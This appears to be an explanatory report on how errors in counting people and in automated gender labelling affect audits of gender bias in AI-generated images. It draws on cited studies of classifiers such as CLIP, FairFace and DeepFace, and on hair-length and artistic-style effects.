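Generators do not always draw the number of people a prompt requests. Wan and Chang dropped Stable Diffusion 2 from the models they planned to test because it failed to draw the two requested people in most pictures. Lyu and colleagues had the opposite problem when they asked for one person and got several.

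Newer generators seem to do better with small groups. In part of the *Spatially Gated* tests on FLUX.1-Dev, the person detector found an average of 2.05 people for prompts requesting two and 3.08 for prompts requesting three, with 80 pictures per group size. These averages could hide errors, since a picture with one person missing and another with one too many would average out to the right number.

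A wrong head count affects the gender share if the extra or missing people have a different gender mix from the rest. Suppose a researcher asks for three doctors 100 times. In 70 pictures, the generator draws two men and one woman. In the other 30, it draws five people, three of them women. Counting everyone gives 160 women among 360 people, or 44%. Counting only the pictures with three people gives 70 women among 210 people, or 33%.

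Both numbers are valid, but the first covers everyone the generator drew and the second covers only the pictures in which it followed the instruction. A researcher who discards the other pictures should report how many there were and who was in them, because a user who asks for three doctors will still receive pictures like them.

### When the detector miscounts

The detector may miscount people even when the generator draws the right number. In a crowd, people hide one another, and the rule that removes duplicate boxes can delete the box of someone who stands close behind another person. The person in front is usually easier to detect, so their box is kept. If a generator tends to put men in front, the count is more likely to miss the women behind them.

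*Spatially Gated* compares four programs for separating people in unfinished pictures. In crowded scenes, where bodies overlap, two of the programs merged some people and split others, and a third sometimes found too many people. Even the best program became less accurate as groups grew from two people to five. An ordinary detector should do better on finished pictures because they are clearer, but it still has to separate overlapping bodies.

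Missed people distort the gender share only if the detector misses women and men at different rates. If f is the true female share of people, and the detector finds a proportion a of the women and b of the men, then:

measured female share = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men, with all the men in the foreground and 40% of the women in the background. If the detector finds 95% of foreground figures and 60% of background ones, it finds 95% of the men but only 81% of the women. The measured share of women is therefore 46% instead of 50%. If all the women were in the background, the measured share would be 39%.

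Girrbach and colleagues' rule drops pictures that show both women and men. If the detector misses a woman who appears small behind a man, the rule counts the picture as male instead of dropping it.

Detectors can also count a reflection as a person, so one hairdresser at a mirror can count as two. If the generator mostly draws women beside mirrors, the reflections add mostly women to the count. Posters, paintings and statues cause similar problems, and their effect depends on the rule for counting pictures with several people.

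In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of judges, 50 show a woman and 50 show a man. Twenty of the women and 20 of the men sit beneath a painted portrait of a man, which the software mistakes for a second person. Counting everyone gives 50 women among 140 people, or 36%. Girrbach and colleagues' rule excludes pictures that contain both women and men, so it drops 20 of the women and none of the men, which gives 38%. Labelling only the largest face gives the correct 50%, provided the faces in the portraits are smaller than the judges' faces. Under Girrbach and colleagues' rule, real men in the background would cause the same loss of women's pictures, even if the software made no detection errors.

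How much these mistakes change real audits depends on whether generators draw women smaller or further back than men. *Spatially Gated* and the group test by Plitsis and colleagues both report gender shares without comparing the sizes of the figures. A researcher could make a first estimate by comparing the areas of the boxes labelled female and male in Girrbach and colleagues' set of millions. That estimate would leave out the people the detector missed, so someone would also have to count the women and men in a sample of pictures by eye.

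## How often are the gender labels wrong on generated images?

Published error rates for gender labels on generated images range from under 1% in one test to 99% for one group of women in another. Most of that spread comes from which images the researchers tested, how they decided the correct label, and whether they reported women and men separately. When researchers report them separately, the software usually mislabels women more often than men.

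### Six thousand pictures labelled by hand

Lyu and colleagues ran the most informative test for readers of audits, because they used neutral prompts and had people supply the correct gender labels. They completed the phrase "a photo of one real person" with 100 words: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, ten activities, ten objects and ten places. Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each generated 20 images per prompt.

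Three of the researchers first agreed on labelling rules, using 150 randomly chosen pictures. Two annotators then labelled all 6,000 pictures separately and met to settle their disagreements. If they could not agree on someone's gender, they counted the picture as unusable.

| Generator | Men | Women | Unusable | Female share of clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 68.8% | 12.9% | 18.3% | 16% |
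| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 72.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 22% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 48.9% | 39.2% | 12.0% | 44% |
| All three | 63.5% | 24.0% | 12.5% | 27% |

Before their discussion, the annotators had a kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people assigning labels at random in the proportions above would agree on about 48% of the pictures, so a kappa of 0.86 means the annotators agreed on roughly 93% and initially differed on about 440 pictures. The kappa doesn't show how many of those disagreements were about gender and how many were about whether the picture was usable.

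The better programs mislabel only 3% to 6% of the clear pictures, so the human labels are probably not exact enough to rank programs that differ by about one percentage point. The hardest cases also ended up in the unusable group, so the accuracy figures describe people whose gender was fairly obvious to a human viewer.

More than half of the 1,441 women in the test came from Dreamlike, and only 258 came from SDXL. The figures for women therefore mostly reflect how well the software labels Dreamlike's images of women.

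### Two ways to fail

A program can label a picture it should have left out, or give the wrong gender to a clear one. Lyu and colleagues measured these errors separately.

Plain CLIP, with its two phrases, assigned a gender label to all 749 unusable pictures. It also underestimated every generator's bias score, which measures gender imbalance in either direction, by 8.8% for SDXL, 4.9% for Dreamlike and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 3. SDXL also had the largest share of unusable pictures, followed by Dreamlike and then Stable Diffusion 3. We would expect this pattern if CLIP's labels were more evenly split for empty or crowded scenes than for clear ones, but three generators are too few to prove it.

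The next table covers the other failure, wrong gender labels. The columns for women and men give recall, the share of each that the program labelled correctly among the clear pictures it kept. The last three columns show how far the program's bias score was from the score based on human labels. CLIP-Prob is CLIP with the 90% confidence threshold, and CLIP-Uncertain is CLIP with an extra phrase for people of uncertain gender.

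| Method | Women | Men | SDXL score | Stable Diffusion 3 score | Dreamlike score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, two phrases | 90.2% | 97.5% | −8.8% | −4.0% | −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 94.3% | 99.7% | +9.0% | +8.8% | +26.9% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.4% | 96.5% | +8.1% | +4.7% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | +5.9% | +3.4% | +4.9% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | +2.1% | No result | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | +0.9% | −1.9% | −2.9% |
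| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | +1.5% | −0.5% | −5.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues' combined method | 92.4% | 99.0% | +0.5% | −1.2% | −0.5% |

Every method had lower recall for women than for men. Face++ mislabelled 23% of the women and 2% of the men. Its figures are not quite comparable with the rest because it returned no results for Stable Diffusion 3, so about three-quarters of the women in its sample came from Dreamlike. For FairFace, the percentages work out to about 170 women labelled as men and 50 men labelled as women.

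Overall accuracy hides much of this problem when most of the people are men. CLIP-Uncertain labelled most of the women in this test as men, but was still right 78% of the time. A program that labelled everyone a man would have been right 73% of the time.

#### A good score from bad labels

MiVOLO mislabelled nearly one woman in five, but it still came closest of the seven existing detectors to the true bias score for both SDXL and Dreamlike, because its mistakes partly cancelled each other out.

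Suppose a program labels a fifth of all women as men. A prompt that produces 15 men and 5 women has a true score of 0.5, but the program mislabels one woman and the score rises to 0.6. A prompt that produces 5 men and 15 women also has a true score of 0.5, but the program mislabels three women and the score falls to 0.2. This test has roughly three male-leaning prompts for every female-leaning one. If the ratio were exactly three to one, the average would stay at 0.5 even though the score for every prompt was wrong.

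Lyu and colleagues therefore also calculated the average error for individual prompts. For Dreamlike, MiVOLO's error was equivalent to about 10 percentage points in the female share, compared with 5 points for FairFace and 4 for the combined method. MiVOLO could be adequate for an audit that reports a single score for a generator, but not for one that ranks occupations.

### High accuracy on a fifth of the pictures

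CLIP-Prob labelled 98.2% of the people correctly, more than any other method. Seshadri and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported a similar figure of 98% agreement with human annotators.

The 98.2% figure covers only the 19% of clear pictures that CLIP-Prob kept. CLIP-Prob gave Dreamlike a bias score of 0.80 instead of 0.63, an overstatement of 27%. Dreamlike was the least lopsided of the three generators, but CLIP-Prob ranked it as more lopsided than Stable Diffusion 3.

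The threshold hardly changed the overall mix of women and men. Lyu and colleagues don't report that mix, but their accuracy figures for women, for men and overall imply that women made up about 28% of the clear pictures that CLIP-Prob kept, compared with 27% of all the clear pictures. Adding up CLIP-Prob's labels would have given nearly the right overall share of women.

For individual prompts, CLIP-Prob's female share was off by an average of 22 to 26 points. Chance could account for much of that error, since only about three pictures were left per prompt. The threshold may also have removed more of the minority gender within some prompts, which can't be seen in the totals.

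#### Missing answers

BLIP-2 has the same recall for women as FairFace, 88.3%, but it gave no usable answer for 36% of the clear pictures. The published figures imply that it answered for about 69% of the men but only half of the women.

Women therefore fell from 27% of the clear pictures to about 22% of those for which BLIP-2 gave an answer. Mislabelling then reduced their share of the labels to 20%. If a missing answer counts as a failure, BLIP-2 labelled only 44% of the women correctly. A researcher who checked its answers by hand would find them accurate and could easily miss the larger error, because the sample would exclude the women for whom it gave no answer.

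#### The combined method

The combined method, which Lyu and colleagues call CLIP-Enhance, gave bias scores within 1.3% of the truth for all three generators.

Most of the improvement over plain CLIP seems to come from leaving out unusable pictures. Recall for women rose only from 90.2% to 92.4%, so the method still labelled about one woman in 13 as a man. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers designed and tested the method on the same 6,000 pictures.

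### How common are unusable pictures?

Being able to leave out unusable pictures matters less if a generator rarely produces them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) generated 15,000 pictures of hospital staff with six models, including SDXL, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and labelled every one by hand. The researchers could not classify 68 pictures (0.5%), most of which showed two people or nobody, and generated replacements for them.

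Both studies included SDXL, so newer models don't readily explain the difference. SDXL made about 2,500 pictures in the hospital study. Even if all 68 unclassifiable pictures were SDXL's, they would be less than 3% of its output, compared with 18% in Lyu and colleagues' test.

The prompts and the labeling rules probably matter more. A prompt for a hospital job calls for a visible person, whereas a prompt such as "a photo of one real person who is ambitious" once produced someone seen from behind. The hospital researchers decided the gender label by majority vote when a surgical mask or cap hid part of the face, while Lyu and colleagues' annotators set aside people whose faces they could not see.

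Newer generators still produce many unclear figures in everyday scenes. In 9% of the 3.2 million images studied by Girrbach and colleagues, there were people but the classifier could not determine anyone's gender.

### DeepFace: 93% right or 11% right?

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other on DeepFace's accuracy. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, DeepFace assigned the correct gender to 92.7% of 1,832 generated faces, compared with 99.7% for FairFace and 99.9% for CLIP. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones.

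#### What the percentages cover

The 92.7% covers both women and men, while the 11.3% covers only women generated with one particular adjective. DeepFace labeled at least 98.5% of the men correctly throughout *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. The paper's results for faces generated from prompts with no adjective make a fairer comparison.

| Generated faces | Women correct | Men correct | Average of the two |
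|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "unhappy" | 11.3% | At least 98.5% | About 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "happy" | 68.7% | At least 98.5% | About 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no adjective | 51.1% | 99.6% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no adjective | 76.5% | 100% | 88% |
| FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, groups | Not given | Not given | 92.7% overall |

With a similar generator, no adjective and both genders included, the conflict shrinks from 93% against 11% to 93% against 88%.

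Despite the favourable result, DeepFace could be much less accurate for one gender than for the other. It made about 134 mistakes on the 1,832 faces. The prompts specified women and men equally often. If about half of the faces were women's and all the mistakes were on those faces, DeepFace's recall for women would be about 85%.

#### Which faces were in the test

*Spatially Gated* kept only pictures with exactly the requested number of detected faces. That rule would have removed many pictures with turned, hidden or badly drawn faces, which are probably harder to label.

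*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* describes no such filter. The researchers generated 200 faces for every combination of adjective, race and gender, using prompts that began "Front photo of a". They then cropped each picture to the face, removing clothes and background. They describe the "unhappy" faces as the most caricatured in the set, with exaggerated frowns in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an older, less groomed look in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

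On the newer generator's images, DeepFace's recall for "unhappy" women fell slightly, to 9.7%, and InsightFace's fell from 28.5% to 12.3%. But DeepFace recognised more of the women when the prompt contained no adjective, and its recall for "unintelligent" women rose from 18.5% to 65.0%.

Race also affected the results. When the prompt had no adjective, DeepFace correctly labelled 32.5% of Black women from Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 56% of White women and 61% of Asian women. InsightFace correctly labelled only 1% of "unhappy" Black women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The InsightFace results need some caution. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts without an adjective, the paper reports 80.9% recall for women, but the recall figures by race average only 62%. The two should match because the groups were the same size. The equivalent DeepFace figures differ by about one point.

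#### Who decided the right answer

Neither team asked people to label the faces. Both put the gender in the prompt and counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt. If a generator draws a man when the prompt asks for a woman, this method counts an accurate label as wrong.

That probably made little difference in *Spatially Gated*. FairFace and CLIP matched the prompt for almost every face, which would be unlikely if the generators had often drawn the wrong gender. CLIP may have had a small advantage because both generators use CLIP's text model to interpret the prompt.

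The "unhappy" women are a less clear case, since a crude caricature might not look like a woman to anyone. FairFace labelled 91.3% of the same faces as women, which is some evidence that most of them did look like women. It also means that FairFace and DeepFace must have given different labels to at least 80% of the faces. FairFace wasn't just labelling every face as a woman, because it labelled almost all the men in the study as men. DeepFace was probably wrong about most of these faces, but a few hundred human labels would have settled the question.

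*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found similar results when it tested FairFace on faces from eight generators, with 4,000 pictures for each emotion and the gender again specified in the prompt. FairFace's gender labels were almost perfect, including for negative emotions. The generators drew more men when a prompt mentioned a negative emotion but no gender. If DeepFace were used to count women in those pictures, the count would be low both because the generators drew fewer women and because DeepFace would miss many of them.

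#### Which figure applies to an audit?

Audits use gender-neutral prompts, but none of these faces came from one. Generated images may show more obvious signs of gender when the prompt specifies a woman than when it doesn't specify gender.

FairFace's results fit that idea. It recognised 96.8% of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the prompt named their gender and contained no adjective, but 88.3% in Lyu and colleagues' test with neutral prompts. Pose could be the main reason for the lower figure, since the first set consisted of front-facing portraits and the second included people at work or in a park. The age of the generators can't be, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also old. Whatever the cause, the 99.7% for FairFace is a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary neutral prompts. Lyu and colleagues' figure is closer to what an auditor needs, although the generators they tested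 are now dated.

### Spot checks

Most researchers who count women and men check a small sample or a different kind of picture, rather than running a test on this scale, and report a single reassuring percentage.

Girrbach and colleagues tested InternVL2-8B on 229 real photographs from the VisoGender collection, each showing one person, and its answers matched the human annotators' correct labels for 228 of them. This shows that the model can label gender in ordinary photographs. In the audit itself, it had to label 5.7 million crops from generated scenes, including small, blurred and partly hidden figures. Pew's classifier lost seven points of accuracy just from moving from its test faces to real search results.

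Girrbach and colleagues inspected some of the pictures labelled unclear, but they don't describe checking blurred figures that the model had labelled as women or men. If everyone in the test photographs was easy to see, that test couldn't show how accurate the labels on blurred figures are.

Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace on 50 generated pictures from their own audit, and it matched one author's labels for 48 of them. Two mismatches in 50 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that the sample is small and that one reviewer's labels can't show how much people would disagree, but they argue that only a huge error in one direction could explain why DeepFace labelled 76% of the people as men.

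DeepFace has mislabeled women as men more often than the reverse. At its recall rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts without an adjective, it would label about 74% of an evenly split set as men. The spot check found two wrong labels out of 50. Errors at DeepFace's rate would have produced about 12, so the check is good evidence that this did not happen across the whole audit. It is much weaker evidence about any one generator, because it included only about ten pictures from each, or about a single occupation such as nursing.

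#### Replacing the hard cases

Some researchers start by removing pictures that are hard to label. For *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three annotators labelled 2,500 pictures from prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". If any annotator was unsure or the three disagreed, the researchers generated a new picture, repeating this until the annotators agreed on every one.

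The final labels are unanimous because the researchers replaced pictures of ambiguous people, so the set can't be used to test how software handles them. If the generator draws ambiguous women more often than ambiguous men, replacing those pictures also lowers the female share. For the numerical results, the researchers used BLIP-2, which seems to have skipped half of the women in Lyu and colleagues' test, although that test used a differently worded question.

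#### When models agree with each other

*Spatially Gated* also reports that FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace largely agreed on gender, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. As with voting, this agreement is reassuring only if the programs don't make the same mistakes.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, contains an extreme example of two vision-language models agreeing with each other but not with people. For a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, the human score was 0.42, and both models gave 4.00. Anyone who compared only the two models would have thought that score was certain. These scores were not gender labels, and overall the models tracked the human scores well for gender, race, age and profession.

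#### A better check

*EquiSteer* (2026) has a stronger design than the spot checks. It sampled 600 of its own generated images, split evenly across two generators and three attributes, and compared labels from two people with those from CLIP and a GPT model. The two people almost never disagreed on gender (kappa of at least 0.98).

That is higher than the 0.86 in Lyu and colleagues' test, where the annotators also had to judge whether each picture was usable. But only 200 of the 600 pictures concerned gender, and half of those came from versions of the generators that the researchers had adjusted to give more balanced results. That leaves 50 pictures from each unadjusted generator. If SDXL produced images of women as rarely as it did for Lyu and colleagues, its 50 would include about eight women, and mislabelling one would change the recall by 12 points.

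## Why do long hair and drawn or painted styles mislead the software?

A gender classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled "woman" or "man". The software adjusts its internal settings until its output matches those labels as often as possible, and it can use anything in the photographs to do so, not just the shape of the face. If most of the women have long hair and most of the men have short hair, using hair length improves the match, so the model comes to rely on it. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it fails for women with short hair and men with long hair.

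Pew Research Center gives the example that a model trained on photographs in which every man wears glasses might rely heavily on glasses to identify men. Equal numbers of women and men don't prevent this kind of error, because a balanced training set can still contain only short-haired men. More varied photographs help. Pew's model trained on a mix of seven collections labelled 87% of the test faces correctly, compared with 74% to 82% for models trained on one collection each. However, the mixed model had an advantage because the test faces came from the same seven collections.

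### Which clues go with the label?

Ordinary photographs contain many clues to the gender label besides the face. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues hid different parts of the pictures in two widely used collections and trained a new classifier on each version. Their score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture labelled female as more female than a random picture labelled male. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

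| What the classifier had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The silhouette has no face, but its outline can show long hair or a skirt. Even average colour helps somewhat to distinguish the men from the women, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were photographed close up.

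These scores describe the photographs, so they don't show how much a particular gender classifier, such as FairFace or CLIP, relies on each clue. The silhouette test also can't separate hair from clothing.

### Short-haired women

Most of the evidence on hair concerns short-haired women whom the software labels as men. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) examines why commercial classifiers did so badly on darker-skinned women. The researchers collected 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through IBM's Watson service. Watson correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

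The researchers noticed that most of the mislabelled women had short hair, so they sorted all the women by hair length. Among darker-skinned women, Watson correctly labelled 75% of those with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. Among lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Of the 33 darker-skinned women whom Watson mislabelled, 29 had short hair.

That last figure is less striking than it sounds, because 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair. About 24 of the 33 errors would therefore have involved short-haired women even if hair made no difference. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The set had about 153 darker-skinned women with short hair, so 29 errors among them would mean 81% accuracy, not 75%. Watson did worse on short hair by either figure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

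The comparison can't show that hair caused the errors, because women with short hair may also have been older or worn less make-up, for example.

#### Taking the hair away

Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the portraits so tightly that no hair remained. Watson's gender service couldn't be restricted to such crops, so they trained new classifiers on photographs of celebrities. One correctly classified 66% of the darker-skinned women, 81% of the lighter-skinned women and more than 90% of the men. Another, built on a more modern network, correctly classified 75% or 82% of the darker-skinned women, depending on its settings, and at least 95% of every other group.

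The researchers concluded that hair length did not drive the unequal accuracy. Their test shows that a classifier can be much worse at recognising darker-skinned women even without using hair. The test doesn't show that Watson made no use of hair, because they ran a different program on the crops. A classifier could rely on hair when it is visible and still have trouble with some women's faces when it isn't.

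To find out what a classifier uses instead, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each portrait that would still produce the same label. For women, it was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips were often pink or red. For men, it was the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from the celebrity photographs to treat make-up as a sign of a woman.

Make-up and grooming might also help explain some errors on generated faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, when the prompt had no adjective, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew women who were closer to its "attractive" faces than to its "unattractive" ones, as measured by CLIP. The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 did the opposite, and DeepFace recognised fewer of its women. This would fit with DeepFace working best on conventionally groomed women, but the two generators differ in many other ways and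 the study did not test this explanation.

### Changing only the hair

A better way to test the effect of hair length is to change it and keep the rest of the face the same. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this with StyleGAN2, a face generator that works from a list of numbers instead of a written prompt. They worked out how to adjust those numbers to change hair length, skin tone or gender, then made 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, one for each combination of shorter or longer hair, lighter or darker skin, and female or male appearance.

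At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine, so the generator had learned the same association as the classifiers. The researchers corrected for this and asked five people to label each trait in every face. They treated the human labels as correct because StyleGAN2 sometimes produced what looked like a man when they had intended a woman. After they removed children, teenagers, unrealistic pictures and faces that were hard to categorise, 5,335 faces remained.

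The study tested two classifiers, one trained on celebrity photographs and the other on the more varied FairFace collection. The error rate for women was higher when their hair was shorter. Skin tone had no consistent effect once the faces were matched. These results are stronger evidence that short hair itself causes errors on women than the parliamentary portraits are, although other details, such as earrings, sometimes changed too.

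For men, hair length made almost no difference, but the test had two weaknesses. The longer hair was only medium length, and StyleGAN2 often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the beards are a likely reason why errors on men did not rise. Their statistical analysis took beards into account but estimated a single effect of hair length for women and men together. The experiment therefore can't show how the software classifies a clean-shaven man with shoulder-length hair.

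### Long-haired men

Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, edited hair, beards and make-up by hand to see how FairFace's output changed. In one of two photographs, removing most of the facial hair changed the label from male to female. Shortening the hair instead produced a moderately confident "male" label, even with make-up added. In the other photograph, longer hair moved the result towards "female".

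These results fit the idea that a beard can offset the effect of long hair. But the researchers edited only two photographs for the gender test, and they warn that their tool can change other features by accident. The experiment shows that hair can affect FairFace's output, but it doesn't measure how often hair causes a wrong label.

The best-known example of a mislabelled long-haired man is Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder. He submitted one photograph of himself to several commercial services, and half labelled him female, according to CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019). Another CU Boulder article mentions his high cheekbones as well as his long, blue-tinted hair. Hair is a plausible reason for the errors, but without a matching picture of him with short hair, nobody can tell how much it contributed.

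*How Computers See Gender*, a larger study by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, did not settle whether long hair misleads the software. It tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram portraits, grouped by the gender hashtag each person used. The services correctly labelled an average of 97.6% of the men who were not transgender, but that average could hide a serious problem with long hair. If 5% of those men had long hair and the software mislabelled half of them but no one else, it would still label 97.5% of the whole group correctly.

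Hair can also cause errors by covering the face. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Women's pictures showed less of the face on average, partly because hair covered the ears and the sides of the face. The software failed to match photographs of the same person more often for women than for men, but this difference largely disappeared when the women and men compared had similar amounts of visible face. Labelling gender is a different task, but a classifier that works from the face would also have less information when hair covers a woman's or a man's cheeks.

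#### Few difficult cases in generated pictures

No published test seems to measure how often classifiers mislabel long-haired men in AI-generated pictures, and existing tests probably include few such men. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers labelled pictures of workers by hand. They found DALL-E's pictures easy to label because the women had long hair, skirts and high heels, and the men had beards and suits. FLUX's people were more varied, and the researchers disagreed about them more often, but unclear cases were still rare.

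The hospital pictures in *Beyond the Prompt* were similar. The researchers found no androgynous people among them.

A classifier that relied heavily on hair could do very well on pictures like these. It might be much less accurate on images from prompts such as "a heavy-metal guitarist", "a Viking" or "an elf prince", which are more likely to show long-haired men.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by generating men with short and long hair, with and without beards, and asking several people to label each picture before running the software. With 400 pictures in each group, they could measure the software's recall to within about five percentage points. Adding short-haired women would show whether the software mistakes them for men as often as it mistakes long-haired men for women.

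### Drawings, paintings and cartoons

When a subject is stylised, the software may miss the face, or find it but assign the wrong gender. The picture may also be ambiguous to people. A single accuracy figure can combine these three problems or leave one out.

Suppose a generator draws 100 cartoon characters whom everyone sees as women. The detector finds 60 of their faces, and the classifier labels 48 of those as female. Accuracy measured only on the detected faces would be 80%, even though the software counted only 48 of the 100 women.

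#### Missing the face

Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, measured how badly ordinary face detectors do on cartoons. They took 25 frames from each of 100 animated films and drew boxes around all 3,700 faces by hand. They trained several detectors on photographs of real people, then trained the same detectors again on cartoon characters. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more faces and falls when it draws boxes in the wrong places.

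| Detector | Trained on real faces | Trained on cartoon faces |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 32% | 79% |
| YOLO26-L | 40% | 81% |
| RT-DETR-L | 41% | 83% |
| YuNet-N | 37% | 66% |

An earlier detector scored 87% on live-action films. RetinaFace, which had the lowest score when trained on real faces, is one of the detectors that DeepFace's developers recommend.

The frames included animals, cars and monsters as well as people, so the problem is probably smaller for drawn humans than the scores suggest. The scores are still a good reason to check a photograph-trained detector before trusting it on cartoons. Detection improved greatly after training on cartoons, which suggests that the main problem is the training pictures and that researchers could fix much of it.

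Tests on paintings can be very small. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) compared face detectors on nine works of art from various periods and chose DeepFace, partly because it also estimates gender and age. Nine pictures can expose a very bad detector, but they are too few to measure how accurate a better one is. A detector that missed a quarter of painted faces would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding all nine.

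DeepFace can be set to label a picture even when it detects no face. Gupta and Brown used that setting, and they acknowledge that DeepFace was trained mostly on real photographs and that its accuracy varies with the style of the picture.

#### Finding the face but getting the gender wrong

There is even less evidence about the labels. No published study appears to test gender classifiers on a large set of anime characters, painted portraits or fantasy figures. Bamman and colleagues matched each face in the films they studied to a list of characters and took the gender from information about the voice actors and from fan websites, instead of using a gender classifier. That wouldn't work for most generated pictures, because no such information exists for a newly invented character.

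The closest evidence comes from *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew caricatured "unhappy" women. FairFace labelled most of them as women, while DeepFace labelled most of them as men. The same exaggerated features can evidently affect two classifiers very differently, so a good result for one on drawings would not show that another is safe to use.

Some drawing styles may also bias the labels toward one gender. Anime artists often give men large eyes, smooth skin and long hair, which a classifier trained on photographs might associate with women. Heavy lines around a drawn woman's nose and forehead could lead the classifier to label her a man. Both predictions are plausible but still need testing.

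Hair may matter more in cartoons than in photographs, because cartoon faces have less detail. When Bamman and colleagues widened their crops by 25% to include more hair and clothing, their best model's success at identifying characters rose from 70% to 77%. Wider crops might also help a gender classifier, but they would make it more prone to judging gender by hair length.

#### When people can't tell either

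Some styles change the gender that human viewers perceive. *NPRportrait 1.0* (Rosin, Lai and colleagues, 2020) applied 11 artistic styles to 60 portrait photographs, divided into three levels of difficulty. Fifty-six people judged the original photographs, and 225 judged the stylised versions.

The most difficult level had 20 portraits, with fewer restrictions on pose, lighting and expression. One of the styles was neural style transfer, in which software redraws a photograph with the textures of an artwork. For five of the portraits, this style moved between a quarter and three-quarters of the viewers' answers from male to female, and for three of those five it changed the majority answer.

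The published measurements seem to be totals for all 20 portraits, so dividing them by 20 gives the average change per portrait. The table shows this for six of the styles. The last column is smaller because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

| Style | Gender answers that changed | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|
| Line drawing in an artist's style | 24% | 7 points towards men |
| Flat portrait in the style of Julian Opie | 20% | 14 points towards men |
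| Neural style transfer | 18% | 12 points towards women |
| Oil painting | 5% | 3 points towards women |
| Watercolour | 4% | 2 points towards women |
| Engraving | 4% | 2 points towards women |

Each stylised picture had about ten viewers on average, so the result for any single portrait is rough. But chance disagreements should affect all the styles about equally, so they can't account for much more than the 4% seen with watercolour and engraving. The larger changes probably come from the styles themselves. The Julian Opie style leaves out most facial detail, and neural style transfer sometimes puts features such as eyes in the wrong place.

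A watercolour filter leaves perceived gender almost unchanged, while a few bold lines can alter it considerably, so a single error rate can't cover all "stylised" images. The researchers also applied these filters to existing photographs and could compare each result with the original, which isn't possible for a picture generated from a prompt.

If six of ten viewers see a woman in a drawing and four see a man, it makes little sense to call the software wrong for choosing "man". "Unclear" would be a better label for that drawing. Researchers who test classifiers on drawings therefore need several people to label each picture, and they should report how often those people disagree instead of dropping the disputed pictures.

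### Why audits ask for realistic pictures

To avoid these problems, many researchers, including Lyu and colleagues, add a word such as "real" or "photorealistic" to the prompt. This makes the pictures more like the photographs that most face detectors and classifiers were trained on, so it should reduce both missed faces and wrong labels.

It also limits the results to one kind of picture. People ask generators for book illustrations, game characters and cartoons, and the share of women in those could be quite different. Adding the word "competent" to the prompt removed every woman from SDXL's portraits, so a word such as "watercolour" or "anime" might change the gender mix too.

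Animated films give some reason to expect a difference. Bamman and colleagues found that female characters had about the same share of screen time in animated films as in live-action ones. But among human characters, women and girls had a much larger share in animation, while animals and other non-human characters were mostly male. A generator trained on both photographs and cartoons may have learned different defaults for each.

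Leaving the style out of the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because the generator might return photographs for some jobs and illustrations for others, and a face detector would probably miss more faces in the illustrations. A fairer comparison would use the same jobs in several styles, with people labelling a sample from each. Otherwise, a difference in the counts for photographs and cartoons might come from the classifier rather than the images themselves.

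## Do the gaps survive correction for wrong labels?

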